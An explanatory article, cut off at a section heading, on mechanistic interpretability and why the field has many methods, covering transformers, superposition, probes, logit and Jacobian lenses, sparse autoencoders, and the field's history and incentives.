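# Why mechanistic interpretability has so many methods and no agreed best one

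## What do mechanistic interpretability methods study?

Mechanistic interpretability is artificial intelligence research that tries to explain how a neural network produces its outputs by examining the computations inside it. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations. The constants in that arithmetic, called parameters, are set by an automatic training process rather than by a programmer. Developers design the training, but *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) observes that in almost all cases they do not understand the mechanisms it produces. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares mechanistic interpretability to trying to turn a compiled program back into readable source code.

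Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) give a stricter definition in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. They require mechanistic work to engage with the model's internals and to support claims about cause and effect by changing those internals. Taken literally, this excludes methods that only read information from a network, but the survey still covers them at length because they supply the targets for later experiments. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) notes that researchers have no consensus on the boundary between mechanistic and other kinds of interpretability.

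### One sentence through a transformer

Most of this research concerns transformers, the type of network behind ChatGPT, Claude and similar assistants. For example, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studies the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. The model continues it with "Austin".

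The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words (this section treats every word as one token). It then looks up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token. The embedding is the starting state of the token's residual stream, a list of numbers that every later part of the network reads from and adds to. This list has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

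The numbers in the stream are activations. They exist only while the model processes a particular input, and the Dallas sentence and a recipe produce different activations even though the model's parameters are the same for both.

The stream then passes through a stack of layers (OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, has 96). Each layer has an attention part and a multilayer perceptron (MLP).

The stream at the final token, "is", starts with no information about Dallas, so the model needs attention heads to move information between tokens. A transformer with no layers would have to predict the next word from "is" alone, and could learn at most which word tends to follow which, as "Obama" follows "Barack". An attention head working on "is" computes a weight for that token and each one before it, takes a weighted sum of what it reads from their streams, and adds the result to the stream at "is".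 If most of the weight falls on "Dallas", the head adds information about Dallas to that stream. Each layer has many heads, which run in parallel and often handle only 64 or 128 numbers each.

The MLP works on one token at a time. It computes a long list of weighted sums of the stream, applies a nonlinear function to each (classically ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero), and adds a weighted combination of the results back to the stream. Each entry in the list is a neuron, and an MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has entries. Researchers often credit MLPs with recalling facts, such as that Dallas is in Texas.

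If $h_\ell$ stands for the residual stream after layer $\ell$, and one leaves out a rescaling step, the whole layer is

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the stream once the attention heads have added their part. After the last layer, a final set of parameters (the unembedding) converts the stream at "is" into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

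Since every part only adds to the stream, the final stream is the embedding plus one contribution from each head and each MLP. A researcher can therefore ask how much one head contributed to the score for "Austin". What a late layer adds still depends on what earlier layers added, so the contributions are not independent.

### Directions, features and circuits

A direction is a fixed weighting of activations. Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the products gives a number that measures how far the activations point in that direction. If the number is high when the text concerns Texas and low otherwise, the direction may represent Texas. Adding a positive multiple of the direction to the stream raises the number. This is the basis of steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by adding to its activations.

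A single neuron is a direction too, with weight one on itself and zero on everything else. Whether it is a sensible direction to study depends on where it is in the model. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toy Models of Superposition* that rotating the residual stream and adjusting the surrounding parameters to match would leave the model's outputs unchanged, so there is no reason to expect the stream's 500th entry, for example, to mean anything in particular. Inside an MLP, however, the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which makes training somewhat more likely to align concepts with neurons.

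The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that directions are the right thing to look for. In its strong form, every concept has a direction, and the activations are approximately a weighted sum of these directions. In its weak form, at least some concepts are represented this way. Barez and colleagues treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation, because steering along single directions often works but some representations in trained networks are clearly not linear.

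"Feature" is harder to define. Loosely, it means a property of the input or of the computation that the network represents internally, such as "this text is about Texas". The field has no accepted definition. Elhage and colleagues considered three in 2022. The first, any function of the input, makes "cat plus car" as good a feature as "cat", which seems wrong. The second, a property that humans understand, excludes any unfamiliar chemistry that a protein-folding network may have discovered. They settled on the third, a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, but conceded that it was slightly circular and advised against getting attached to any definition too early.

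According to *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025), part of the confusion over the word "feature" is that people use it both for the thing inside the model that carries information (a neuron, a direction) and for the information carried (a curve, the Golden Gate Bridge). Definitions in newer papers still differ. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) defines a feature as a subspace, meaning a direction or a set of directions taken together, whether or not it means anything. Barez and colleagues require a feature to be a geometric structure that both predicts a concept and causally matters to it. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* uses the word only for one unit of a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary.

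Suppose a researcher finds a direction that tracks Texas perfectly, but changing it has no effect. It is a feature under the first of these definitions but not the second. Under the third, it is a feature only if an autoencoder learned it. Two papers may therefore count different features in the same model only because they define "feature" differently.

A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers think carries out a particular behaviour. Its nodes can be attention heads and MLPs, or features. For the Dallas sentence, Lindsey and colleagues drew a circuit in which features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to promote the output "Austin". They also found shortcut reasoning alongside this two-step route. Other researchers look for the smallest set of components that reproduces a capability across a dataset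 of prompts, and their circuit for naming state capitals might differ from the one for this sentence.

### Three concepts in two dimensions

Many neurons respond to several seemingly unrelated things, a property called polysemanticity, so researchers cannot interpret a network by assigning one concept to each neuron. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. Attention heads can also be polysemantic.

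The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. (The number of dimensions is just the number of activations in the list.)

The activations of two neurons can be plotted on a flat sheet, with one axis for each neuron. Three arrows of equal length start at the centre, 120 degrees apart. The arrow to (1, 0) stands for Texas, the arrow to (−0.5, 0.87) for cooking, and the arrow to (−0.5, −0.87) for French. Adding a concept's arrow to the activations stores that concept. To read it back, each activation is multiplied by the matching coordinate of the concept's arrow, the two products are added, and a negative result is replaced with zero.

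| Concepts present | The two activations | Readout for Texas | Readout for cooking | Readout for French |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Texas | 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Texas and cooking | 0.5, 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A concept that appears alone is recovered perfectly. When two appear together, each is recovered at half strength, and when all three do, they cancel out. Whether the scheme is worth using despite this interference depends on how often the concepts coincide. If each appears independently in 1% of inputs, only about 1% of the inputs that contain any of them contain more than one. If each appears in half of all inputs, concepts interfere half the time and the scheme is close to useless.

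Elhage and colleagues found the same trade-off in small networks trained to represent five artificial features, of unequal importance, in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network represented four features as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. Wider networks have much more room, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. They can in principle represent far more features than they have dimensions, with little interference between any two. Rare features are the natural candidates for sharing dimensions in this way; *From Approximation to Emergence* suggests that frequent or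 safety-critical ones may need cleaner directions.

Superposition makes polysemantic neurons unavoidable. Every concept's arrow has a nonzero coordinate on at least one neuron. With three arrows and two neurons, at least two arrows must share a neuron, and that neuron responds to both concepts.

Polysemantic neurons, which respond to more than one concept, do not prove that a network uses superposition. If two concepts are represented by directions at right angles to each other but tilted 45 degrees from the axes of two neurons, both neurons respond to both concepts, even though there are as many neurons as concepts. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees separates the concepts completely. No rotation can do that for three concepts in a plane, so the difference matters to anyone building a tool to undo the mixing. According to *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024), Lecomte and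 colleagues showed mathematically that random starting parameters can leave neurons polysemantic even when neurons outnumber features. Some neurons may also only seem polysemantic because they track a single concept for which humans have no word. Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. They add that sparse autoencoders and similar tools can recover readable features where there is no superposition, so the success of those tools does not settle whether superposition occurs.

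### Present in the model, or used by it

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property from a model's activations. If a probe separates Texas sentences from California sentences almost without error, the activations contain that information, but the model may not use it to answer "Austin". The activations might contain "Dallas", from which the probe can predict Texas, while the model goes straight from "Dallas" to "Austin" because it has memorised the pair. Joshi and colleagues make this point about refusal, where a model declines harmful requests. A layer whose activations predict refusal may only reflect an earlier concept that influences both the layer and the refusal.

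To find out, researchers have to change the activations and watch the output. Lindsey and colleagues first found California features by running the same sentence with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". When they suppressed the Texas features and switched on the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". When they suppressed the Dallas features instead, the Texas features weakened, while the features for naming a capital stayed largely unchanged. A memorised direct link from Dallas to Austin would not predict either result.

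Interventions support weaker conclusions than people often draw from them. Joshi and colleagues use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of three questions: whether A goes along with B, whether changing A changes B, and whether changing A would have changed B in this one case. Evidence that answers a lower question does not answer a higher one. An experiment that changes refusal by changing some activations answers the second question, but only for the prompts tested. It does not show that the experimenters have found the only refusal mechanism, or that the effect will survive a new jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to drop its safeguards). A direction that steers refusal may be one of several structures in the model that can do so.

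### No answer key

Sharkey and colleagues break reverse engineering into three steps: take the network apart, describe what the parts do, and test the descriptions. The third step is much harder for a trained language model than for ordinary software. A description of a compiled program could in principle be compared with the source code a person wrote, but a language model has no such source code. Although researchers can inspect every parameter and activation, nobody has the correct explanation to check a method's output against.

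How plausible an explanation sounds to people is a poor guide to whether it is correct. A small transformer that learned modular addition (clock arithmetic) used Fourier transforms to do it, a strategy that Sharkey and colleagues say researchers understood only in retrospect. Someone judging explanations by how natural they sound would have rejected this one. More experiments help, but according to Joshi and colleagues, they only narrow the candidates to a class of explanations that all fit the tests so far.

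Researchers know the answer when they build the problem themselves, as Elhage and colleagues did with five artificial features, but Elhage and colleagues thought it "very unclear" what carries over to real networks. Lindsey and colleagues report that their circuit diagrams for Claude 3.5 Haiku gave "satisfying insight" on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They used interventions to test the cases they published, but the figure of a quarter rests on their own judgment of which results were satisfying.

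## Why did so many methods appear within a few years?

Many of today's methods began as attempts to fix problems with earlier ones. In 2020 Chris Olah and other researchers at OpenAI started the Circuits thread, a series of articles that examined an image classifier neuron by neuron. One neuron responded to curves, and its connections led to neurons that responded to more complex shapes. If every neuron had been as easy to interpret as that one, researchers could have worked out what each responded to, read the connections between them, and needed few other tools.

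### Repairs to repairs

Many neurons turned out to be polysemantic. Lee Sharkey, in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (2025), traces the first observation of such neurons in deep networks to 2016 and credits Olah with pointing out in 2018 how much trouble they would cause. After Elhage and colleagues published on superposition in 2022, researchers looked for a way to separate the overlapping directions and settled on sparse dictionary learning, the technique behind sparse autoencoders. The first papers came out in 2022 and 2023. By mid-2024, according to Barez and colleagues, researchers were using the technique to extract features from models with billions of parameters.

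The dictionaries had faults too. They tended to understate how strongly a feature was active, a problem called shrinkage, and several groups redesigned the autoencoder to correct it. A small dictionary missed features, but a larger one could split a feature into narrower ones, so there was no natural size to choose. A general feature sometimes failed to activate on inputs where a more specific one did. Some representations seemed to need several directions at once, and others seemed to spread over several layers. Sharkey complains that the partial fixes for these problems do not fit together.

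Each newer family of methods addresses part of this list. Circuit tracing, which produced the Dallas diagram, uses dictionaries trained to reproduce what the MLPs compute, so that researchers can follow one feature's effect on another across layers. Parameter decomposition splits the network's parameters, instead of its activations, into components that must add up to the originals. Sharkey argues that this requirement rules out missing pieces and limits how finely the method can split the parameters. Natural-language readers address the labour of inspecting millions of dictionary entries, which nobody can do by hand. Researchers had language models write the descriptions, and some now train a language model to answer questions about activations directly, without a dictionary.

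Sharkey takes his framework from Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science who described fields as working within shared assumptions until unsolved anomalies cause a crisis. He thinks dictionaries reached such a crisis in early 2025, when Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported disappointing results on practical tasks. Sharkey's team develops parameter decomposition, so he has a stake in a history where dictionaries fail and parameter decomposition comes next. He concedes that, as of mid-2025, his methods were not scalable or robust enough to prove the point in practice. He also praises that year's circuit-tracing work, which relies on dictionaries.

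Only some of the methods belong to this chain of repairs, though. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) lists eleven milestones from 2020 to 2023, seven of which concern finding circuits or testing causal claims. The table combines the paper's milestones with developments that Sharkey and Barez and colleagues describe.

| Years | Reading or decomposing the network | Finding circuits and testing causes |
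| --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 | Logit lens, which turns activations midway through a model into token predictions | Circuits in an image model; causal mediation analysis of GPT-2; causal abstraction |
| 2021–2022 | Mathematical framework for transformers; superposition in toy models; first sparse dictionaries | Path patching |
| 2023 | Sparse autoencoders on language models; sparse probes | Automated circuit discovery; causal abstraction as a general framework |
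| 2024–2026 | Larger and redesigned dictionaries; parameter decomposition; natural-language readers | Circuit tracing |

Most of the methods in the right-hand column arose for reasons other than the failure of dictionaries. Causal mediation analysis and causal abstraction grew out of the general study of cause and effect, and researchers applied both to language models before anyone had trained a sparse autoencoder on one.

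### Old methods and new arrivals

Some of the ideas and methods predate the boom. Neuroscientists had described neurons with mixed responses by the late 1990s and had used sparse dictionaries since 1996. Language-processing researchers were training probes on neural networks by 2016. These methods look recent partly because the people who made them popular came from other fields.

Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, call this a historical accident. When Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020, machine learning researchers worked mostly on image classification, and they interpreted image classifiers mostly with saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that matter most to the output. Researchers had started to doubt these maps, and Olah wanted a name that distinguished circuit analysis from them. The two approaches did differ in computer vision, but in 2021 Olah's group,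 by then at Anthropic, turned to language models. Other researchers were already training probes, studying attention heads and intervening on neurons in these models, and had run their own popular workshop since 2018.

Many of the newcomers came from outside language processing, or from outside machine learning. They believed that language models might threaten human survival and that understanding the models would reduce the danger. Until mid-2023, they shared most of their research on forums such as LessWrong, on Discord and Slack, or at invitation-only workshops. Some opposed formal publication because it might speed up the development of dangerous capabilities. Many language-processing researchers therefore did not know that a second community was working on the same models. When the newcomers' papers reached academic conferences, these researchers complained on social media that the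 newcomers were reinventing their tools.

Researchers in causal abstraction call activation patching an interchange intervention, so a newcomer who counts methods by name may count it twice. In a popular 2022 guide, Neel Nanda, a leading researcher in the new mechanistic interpretability community, credited the technique to ROME, a paper from that year on editing facts in language models. Two other groups had already used it on neural networks in 2020. Nanda also classed patching as mechanistic but ROME as not mechanistic, even though ROME relies on patching.

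Saphra and Wiegreffe both come from natural language processing, and much of their evidence for the quarrel consists of tweets. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka tell a similar story but draw on Saphra and Wiegreffe's account, so they add little independent support. The histories of patching and probing are easier to check. Critics had noticed years earlier that, in badly designed experiments, probes seemed to extract more information from random embeddings than from trained ones. Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that sparse autoencoders inherit many of the old objections to probes, including the lack of causal evidence. Researchers who had read the earlier literature might have tested for these problems sooner.

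Researchers still disagree about what "mechanistic" means. Saphra and Wiegreffe find four uses:

- research that identifies causal mechanisms inside a network;
- any research on a network's internals;
- anything by members of the newer community;
- all interpretability research, especially on language models.

Some causal-inference researchers want a stricter definition than any of these, under which an explanation must cover the complete causal path from input to output. That would exclude the discovery of induction heads, one of the field's best-known results. These attention heads help a model continue a repeated pattern, for example by predicting "B" after "ABABA", but the discovery does not explain how the model recognises that the pattern repeats.

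The term "mechanistic interpretability" is now mostly used broadly. The call for papers from the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2025) invited anything that helps people use a network's internal states to understand it, and promised "an expansive view" of the topic. The LessWrong post *what did scheming mech interp mean pre 2023* lists "mech interp" among phrases whose meaning has changed. When a reader asked whether people used it for linear probes, another pointed to the posters from the 2026 workshop. The broad usage makes the field look more divided than a narrow definition would, because tools with separate histories and purposes now share a name, so people ask which of them is best.

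### Different parts, different purposes

Researchers also disagree about what a network's basic parts are, so relabelling cannot explain everything. Olah's group said in 2020 that they were features. Sharkey says they are mechanisms, and defines a feature as a property of the input that activates a mechanism. For example, to study how a model recalls that Dallas is in Texas, a researcher using dictionary learning looks for a Texas feature in the activations. A researcher using parameter decomposition looks for the piece of the parameters that stores the fact, and expects that deleting it won't change how the model handles unrelated text, such as a recipe. A researcher studying attention heads identifies which heads carried the information to the final token. All three answers could be right, and it is hard to see what single score would rank them.

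Researchers disagree about which units to analyze partly because they proposed new units when the old ones proved inadequate, and the old ones stayed in use. Each kind of unit needs its own methods for finding the parts, describing them and intervening on them, so each new kind adds several methods.

Researchers also want different things from an explanation. Barez and colleagues describe some who want to monitor or steer models now, without needing to understand them completely, and others who want a full causal account even if it takes a lot of resources. Some study how mechanisms form during training instead of analysing a finished model. Others want to automate the work, or to have models explain their own internals. In *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, Lee and Arcuschin Moreno say they designed the 2026 workshop's programme to encourage debate between "pragmatic" and "ambitious"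 approaches.

A probe that reliably detects deception meets the needs of someone building a monitor, but it is of little use to someone who wants to know how the model computes the deception. Such differences in purpose help explain why methods stay in use. They explain less well why new methods appear, because a new purpose does not always require a new method. People have used sparse autoencoders, for example, both to look for readable structure and to attempt practical tasks.

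### Why few methods drop out

Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that explainability research should put foundations ahead of new techniques, because it has been building methods before deciding what they are for or how to evaluate them. They analysed 617 papers on explaining machine-learning models from three leading conferences in 2023 and 2024. Of these, 77% proposed a new method and only 11% formally defined what an explanation should achieve.

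A language model did the classifying, and its labels matched the researchers' on 88% of a sample of only 25 answers, so the percentages are approximate. The 77% would also be more informative alongside a figure for other areas of machine learning, where proposing a method is a common way to get published. Only 19% of the papers concerned mechanistic interpretability. Moshkovitz and colleagues mainly criticize methods meant to give developers or other users useful explanations, and they largely exempt research on model internals aimed at scientific understanding.

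The shortage of definitions seems more important than a shortage of tests, since 56% of the same papers claimed to evaluate faithfulness. Two methods can each pass the test their inventors chose, but without an agreed purpose for the explanation or a known correct answer to compare it with, those results give no reason to prefer either method. When *MIB* (2025) proposed a benchmark for mechanistic interpretability, it was still unclear how to tell whether new methods improved on earlier work. Existing benchmarks compared methods within one class, or on particular tasks and models.

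Users do not weed out flawed methods very effectively either. Moshkovitz and colleagues asked 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explainability methods how they chose them. About half cited ease of implementation or good documentation, and nearly as many cited popularity. Fewer than a third cited rigorous research. The survey was small, and most respondents used older techniques that attribute an output to parts of the input, but the same incentives plausibly apply to anyone choosing between interpretability tools. A well-documented method can keep its users even after researchers have found serious problems with it.

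### Blogs, money and 801 submissions

Fast publication helped people produce variants. The logit lens first appeared in a 2020 blog post by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka describe seven more "lenses", including the tuned lens, the future lens and the diffusion lens. Sparse autoencoders spread even faster. Anthropic published promising results in October 2023, and Saphra and Wiegreffe cite eleven examples of the follow-up work from 2024 alone. In one of these, the research group EleutherAI released autoencoders for every layer of Llama 3 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, so other researchers didn't have to train their own.

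The best growth figures come from the field's main workshop. *An analysis of AI-generated content at the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop* (Arditi, Arcuschin and Lee, 2026) reports 143 submissions in 2024, 320 in 2025 and 801 in 2026, although the 2026 edition came only seven months after the previous one. Over 600 people attended in 2025. Academic databases give much lower numbers. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka searched Web of Science for "mechanistic interpretability" and found 3 publications for 2022, 9 for 2023 and 23 for 2024. The workshop alone received about six times as many submissions in 2024 as the database recorded publications, a rough indication of how much the database misses.

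Workshop submissions grew faster than the number of people and ideas behind them. Papers with a single author rose from 9% of submissions in 2024 to 24% in 2026, and more people submitted several papers at once. AI tools probably account for some of this. Arditi and colleagues used software that detects AI-written text and found that such text had become more common, and that single-author papers contained more of it than average. They rejected 59 of the 801 submissions before review because of incomprehensible abstracts or badly fabricated references. They do not estimate how much of the growth came from AI and how much from new researchers.

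Rapid growth also doesn't explain the main families of methods well, because probes, patching, causal abstraction, sparse autoencoders, circuit tracing and parameter decomposition all existed by mid-2025, before submissions jumped from 320 to 801. The additional researchers probably produced more variants and more papers applying known methods to new models.

The role of money is harder to judge. Saphra and Wiegreffe say that charities associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its resources, have given "millions" in grants for mechanistic interpretability. They give no total or dates, so we can't tell from this whether funding rose before or after the methods multiplied. They also describe how money and enthusiasm drew established language-processing researchers to the label. This is better evidence for why so many researchers now call their work mechanistic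 than for why anyone invented a particular technique.

### The case for many methods

A young science may need many methods. Barez and colleagues decline to argue for a single approach, and attribute the variety of approaches to the difficulty of the problem and to uncertainty about what success would look like. If nobody knows whether features or mechanisms are the right parts to study, it would be risky for every researcher to study the same one.

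Several methods also answer different questions, so which one is best depends on what someone wants to know. For the Dallas sentence, a probe can look for information about Texas, activation patching can test whether the model uses it, and training-data attribution, which looks for the training examples behind a behaviour, may help find where the model learned it.

Supporters of this view can point to deep learning, where useful methods came long before a theory of why they worked. Moshkovitz and colleagues reject the comparison because deep-learning researchers could see predictions and benchmark scores improve. Explainability has no such clear signal, so they think more methods are likely to add to the confusion. This is a good reply when several methods claim to do the same job. It is less convincing for the probe, patching and training-data attribution in the Texas example, since nobody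 needs to choose between them.

Another worry is that many methods could all miss the same thing. Daniel Tan, in *mech interp lacks good paradigms* (2024), cites a well-known exercise that applied neuroscience techniques to a microprocessor, which engineers understand completely. Disabling parts of the chip, much as ablation disables parts of a network, failed to reveal how it was organised. Tan also cites Kuhn's view that research without a shared paradigm amounts to collecting facts more or less at random. Sharkey thinks interpretability does have a paradigm, inherited from neuroscience, which includes the ideas of representations and of neurons that jointly encode them. This is not very reassuring, since he also thinks neuroscience has made limited progress with that paradigm.

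Even correct partial answers may not add up to an understanding of the whole system. *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (Kästner and Crook, 2024) raises this objection to the divide-and-conquer approach of explainable AI and recommends mechanistic interpretability as the remedy. The same objection now applies to mechanistic interpretability, unless researchers find ways to combine what they learn about one model from a probe, a circuit and a parameter component.

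Pluralism is hardest to defend within a single family of methods. Two sparse autoencoders trained on the same layer are supposed to recover the same features, so a difference in purpose can't explain why they return different lists. If the lists differ, at least one is not a complete list of the features the model uses.

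## How do methods that decode or decompose a model's internals work?

Two autoencoders can return different lists of features because each learns its own vocabulary of directions. Other methods fix the vocabulary in advance. Probes use concepts the researcher picks, lenses use the model's output tokens, and natural-language readers use English. In each case, the researcher reads the activations through a decoder, which may be a short list of weights or a complete language model. A more powerful decoder finds information that a simpler one misses, but makes it harder to tell how much of the answer came from the activations and how much from the decoder.

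### Probes and control tasks

To build a probe for Texas, a researcher collects a few thousand sentences, half of them about Texas, runs the model on each one and records the residual stream at a chosen layer and token. The simplest probe computes

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

where $h$ is the recorded list of activations, $w$ is a list of weights, $b$ is a constant and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ until $p$ is close to 1 for the Texas sentences and close to 0 for the others. The researcher then measures accuracy on new sentences. Besides a probability for each input, this yields a direction, $w$, which is a candidate for steering.

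Using a linear probe like this assumes that one weighted sum is enough to read the property, and that the labels separate the property from anything that tends to occur with it. If most of the Texas sentences mention ranches, the probe may detect ranches instead. New sentences from the same collection won't reveal the mistake, so the researcher also needs to test the probe on Texas sentences without ranches and sentences about ranches in Montana.

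A probe can also learn the task for itself. Activations at a word usually identify the word, so a large probe trained to tell nouns from verbs can memorise which words are usually nouns. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed the control task to detect this. The researcher gives every word a random label, the same one wherever the word occurs, and trains an identical probe to predict these labels. Because the labels are random, the language model should not represent them, so the probe can only do well by memorising.

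Selectivity is a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Suppose one probe scores 97% on nouns and verbs and 92% on the random labels, while a simpler probe scores 95% and 60%. The simpler probe is slightly less accurate but much more informative about the network, because its selectivity is 35 points instead of 5.

This is a good reason to prefer linear probes, but they miss information that the network stores nonlinearly, so a property can be present even when the probe scores low. A high score, even with good selectivity, doesn't show that the model uses the property.

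### Logit, tuned and Jacobian lenses

A lens needs no labeled data. The logit lens applies the unembedding directly to the residual stream after some middle layer, skipping the remaining layers, and produces a ranking of every token in the vocabulary. On the Dallas sentence, a researcher might hope to see "Texas" near the top in the middle layers and "Austin" near the top in later ones.

This assumes that middle layers store information in the format that the unembedding reads. The assumption is reasonable near the end of the network, because each layer only adds to the stream, but it gets worse in earlier layers, where decoding often produces nonsense. The tuned lens trains a separate correction for each layer to match the model's final output. The correction can use anything in the activations that correlates with "Austin", even if the model hasn't computed "Austin" yet. Gurnee and colleagues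 (2026) found in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that the tuned lens tended to skip to the answer when they were looking for the steps before it.

They proposed the Jacobian lens instead. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives, in which each entry gives the change in one output number per unit change in one input number. Here the inputs are the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and token $t$, and the outputs are the final residual stream at the same token or a later one, $t'$. Gurnee and colleagues average these tables over token positions and over 1,000 prompts:

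$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

$W_U$ is the unembedding, "norm" is the model's usual rescaling step, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. The top tokens are the ones that these activations would, on average, make the model more likely to produce now or later. Replacing $J_\ell$ with the identity matrix, which leaves the activations unchanged, gives the logit lens.

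In one experiment, researchers prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to evaluate 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting. Partway through the sentence, the lens returned "arithmetic" at early layers, "nine" at later ones and "seven" at still later ones. None of these words appeared in the output.

Interventions support some of these readings. Gurnee and colleagues had the model think of an item in a category, such as a sport, then swapped the lens direction for that item with the direction for another. The new item reached the model's top five outputs in 88% of trials. They also split ordinary concept directions into a part that a few lens directions could reproduce and a remainder. Swapping along the first part worked in 59% of trials and swapping along the remainder in 5%, although the first part typically accounted for only 6–7% of the concept direction's variance. So the lens finds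 directions that affect what the model can report. The same experiments provide much less evidence about the rest of the computation, because the lens directions never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in the activations.

Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, worked out which directions survive the averaging. They show that the strength of the lens's response to a direction $v$ is a product of three factors:

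$$\|J_\ell v\| = a(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,\rho_c(v)$$

The first factor is the average size of the effect that a small change along $v$ has on the final stream. The other two lie between 0 and 1 and measure how consistent that effect is across later token positions and across contexts. If a direction pushes the output strongly one way in half of all contexts and equally strongly the opposite way in the other half, $\rho_c$ is zero and the lens misses the direction. Ostrow and colleagues give the example of a prompt containing "today is opposite day", after which the model has to process many concepts differently.

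None of the three factors depends on how much of the activations' variance a direction explains, so the small share that Gurnee and colleagues measured neither shows that the lens directions are unimportant nor provides special evidence for a "workspace". Ostrow and colleagues also found that the averaged Jacobian looked unlike the individual ones in four open models. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) finds most of the signal in a small fraction of token pairs, treats the rest as noise, and proposes building the lens from only the strongest pairs.

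The basic Jacobian lens also has no vocabulary entry for a concept that takes several tokens to write, and its readings in roughly the first third of the model are mostly uninterpretable. Gurnee and colleagues still found the much simpler logit lens useful because it captured much of the same structure, though somewhat less reliably.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder learns its own vocabulary. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, recorded 8 billion lists of activations from the MLP of a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons, and trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 directions on them. The encoder decides how active each dictionary entry is:

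$$f(x) = \text{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big)$$

The decoder adds up the entries' directions in those amounts:

$$\hat{x} = W_d f(x) + b_d$$

Training minimises

$$L = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

Here $x$ is the list of activations, each column of $W_d$ is the direction of one entry, and $b_d$ and $b_e$ are constants that the autoencoder learns. The first part of the loss is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which discourages using many entries at once, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly. The columns of $W_d$ all have length one, since otherwise training could reduce the penalty without using fewer entries, by making the entries' activations tiny and the columns long.

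To see how the loss behaves, suppose $\lambda$ is 0.1 and the dictionary contains the three arrows for Texas, cooking and French, 120 degrees apart in two dimensions. Suppose also that the arrows serve as the encoder weights, with the constants at zero. The encoder then gives the same readouts as before, and the autoencoder perfectly reconstructs $x = (1, 0)$, a sentence about Texas alone.

A sentence about Texas and cooking gives $x = (0.5, 0.87)$, and here three outcomes are worth comparing.

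| Dictionary | Active entries | Squared error | Penalty | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three entries, simple encoder | Texas 0.5, cooking 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Three entries, correct answer | Texas 1, cooking 1 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Four entries | "Texas and cooking" 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

An encoder that computes each entry as one weighted sum followed by a ReLU can't give the correct answer here while still handling each concept alone and the other pairs. In the last row, using an extra entry that points straight at $(0.5, 0.87)$ gives a lower loss than the correct answer. The encoder can produce this answer by doubling every weighted sum and subtracting one, so that each entry responds only when the activations line up with it. The Texas entry is then zero on a sentence about Texas.

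The extra entry may be an artefact, or the network may represent Texan cooking as a separate concept. The loss is the same in either case. A sparse autoencoder is based on the assumption that activations are sums of directions, with only a few active at a time. Training searches for the description of this form with the lowest loss, which may not be the one the network uses.

Bricken and colleagues chose a simple encoder partly because they worried that a stronger algorithm would recover features that the network itself could not access. Large probes raise the same worry. They also looked for a single metric for whether an autoencoder was working, but found none they considered satisfactory.

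A dictionary's entries have no labels when training ends, so people or language models inspect the inputs that activate each entry most strongly and write a description. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), a label that performs well may fail when the data change. For example, an entry labelled "Texas" based on news articles might respond to something else in computer code.

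### Dead features, splitting and absorption

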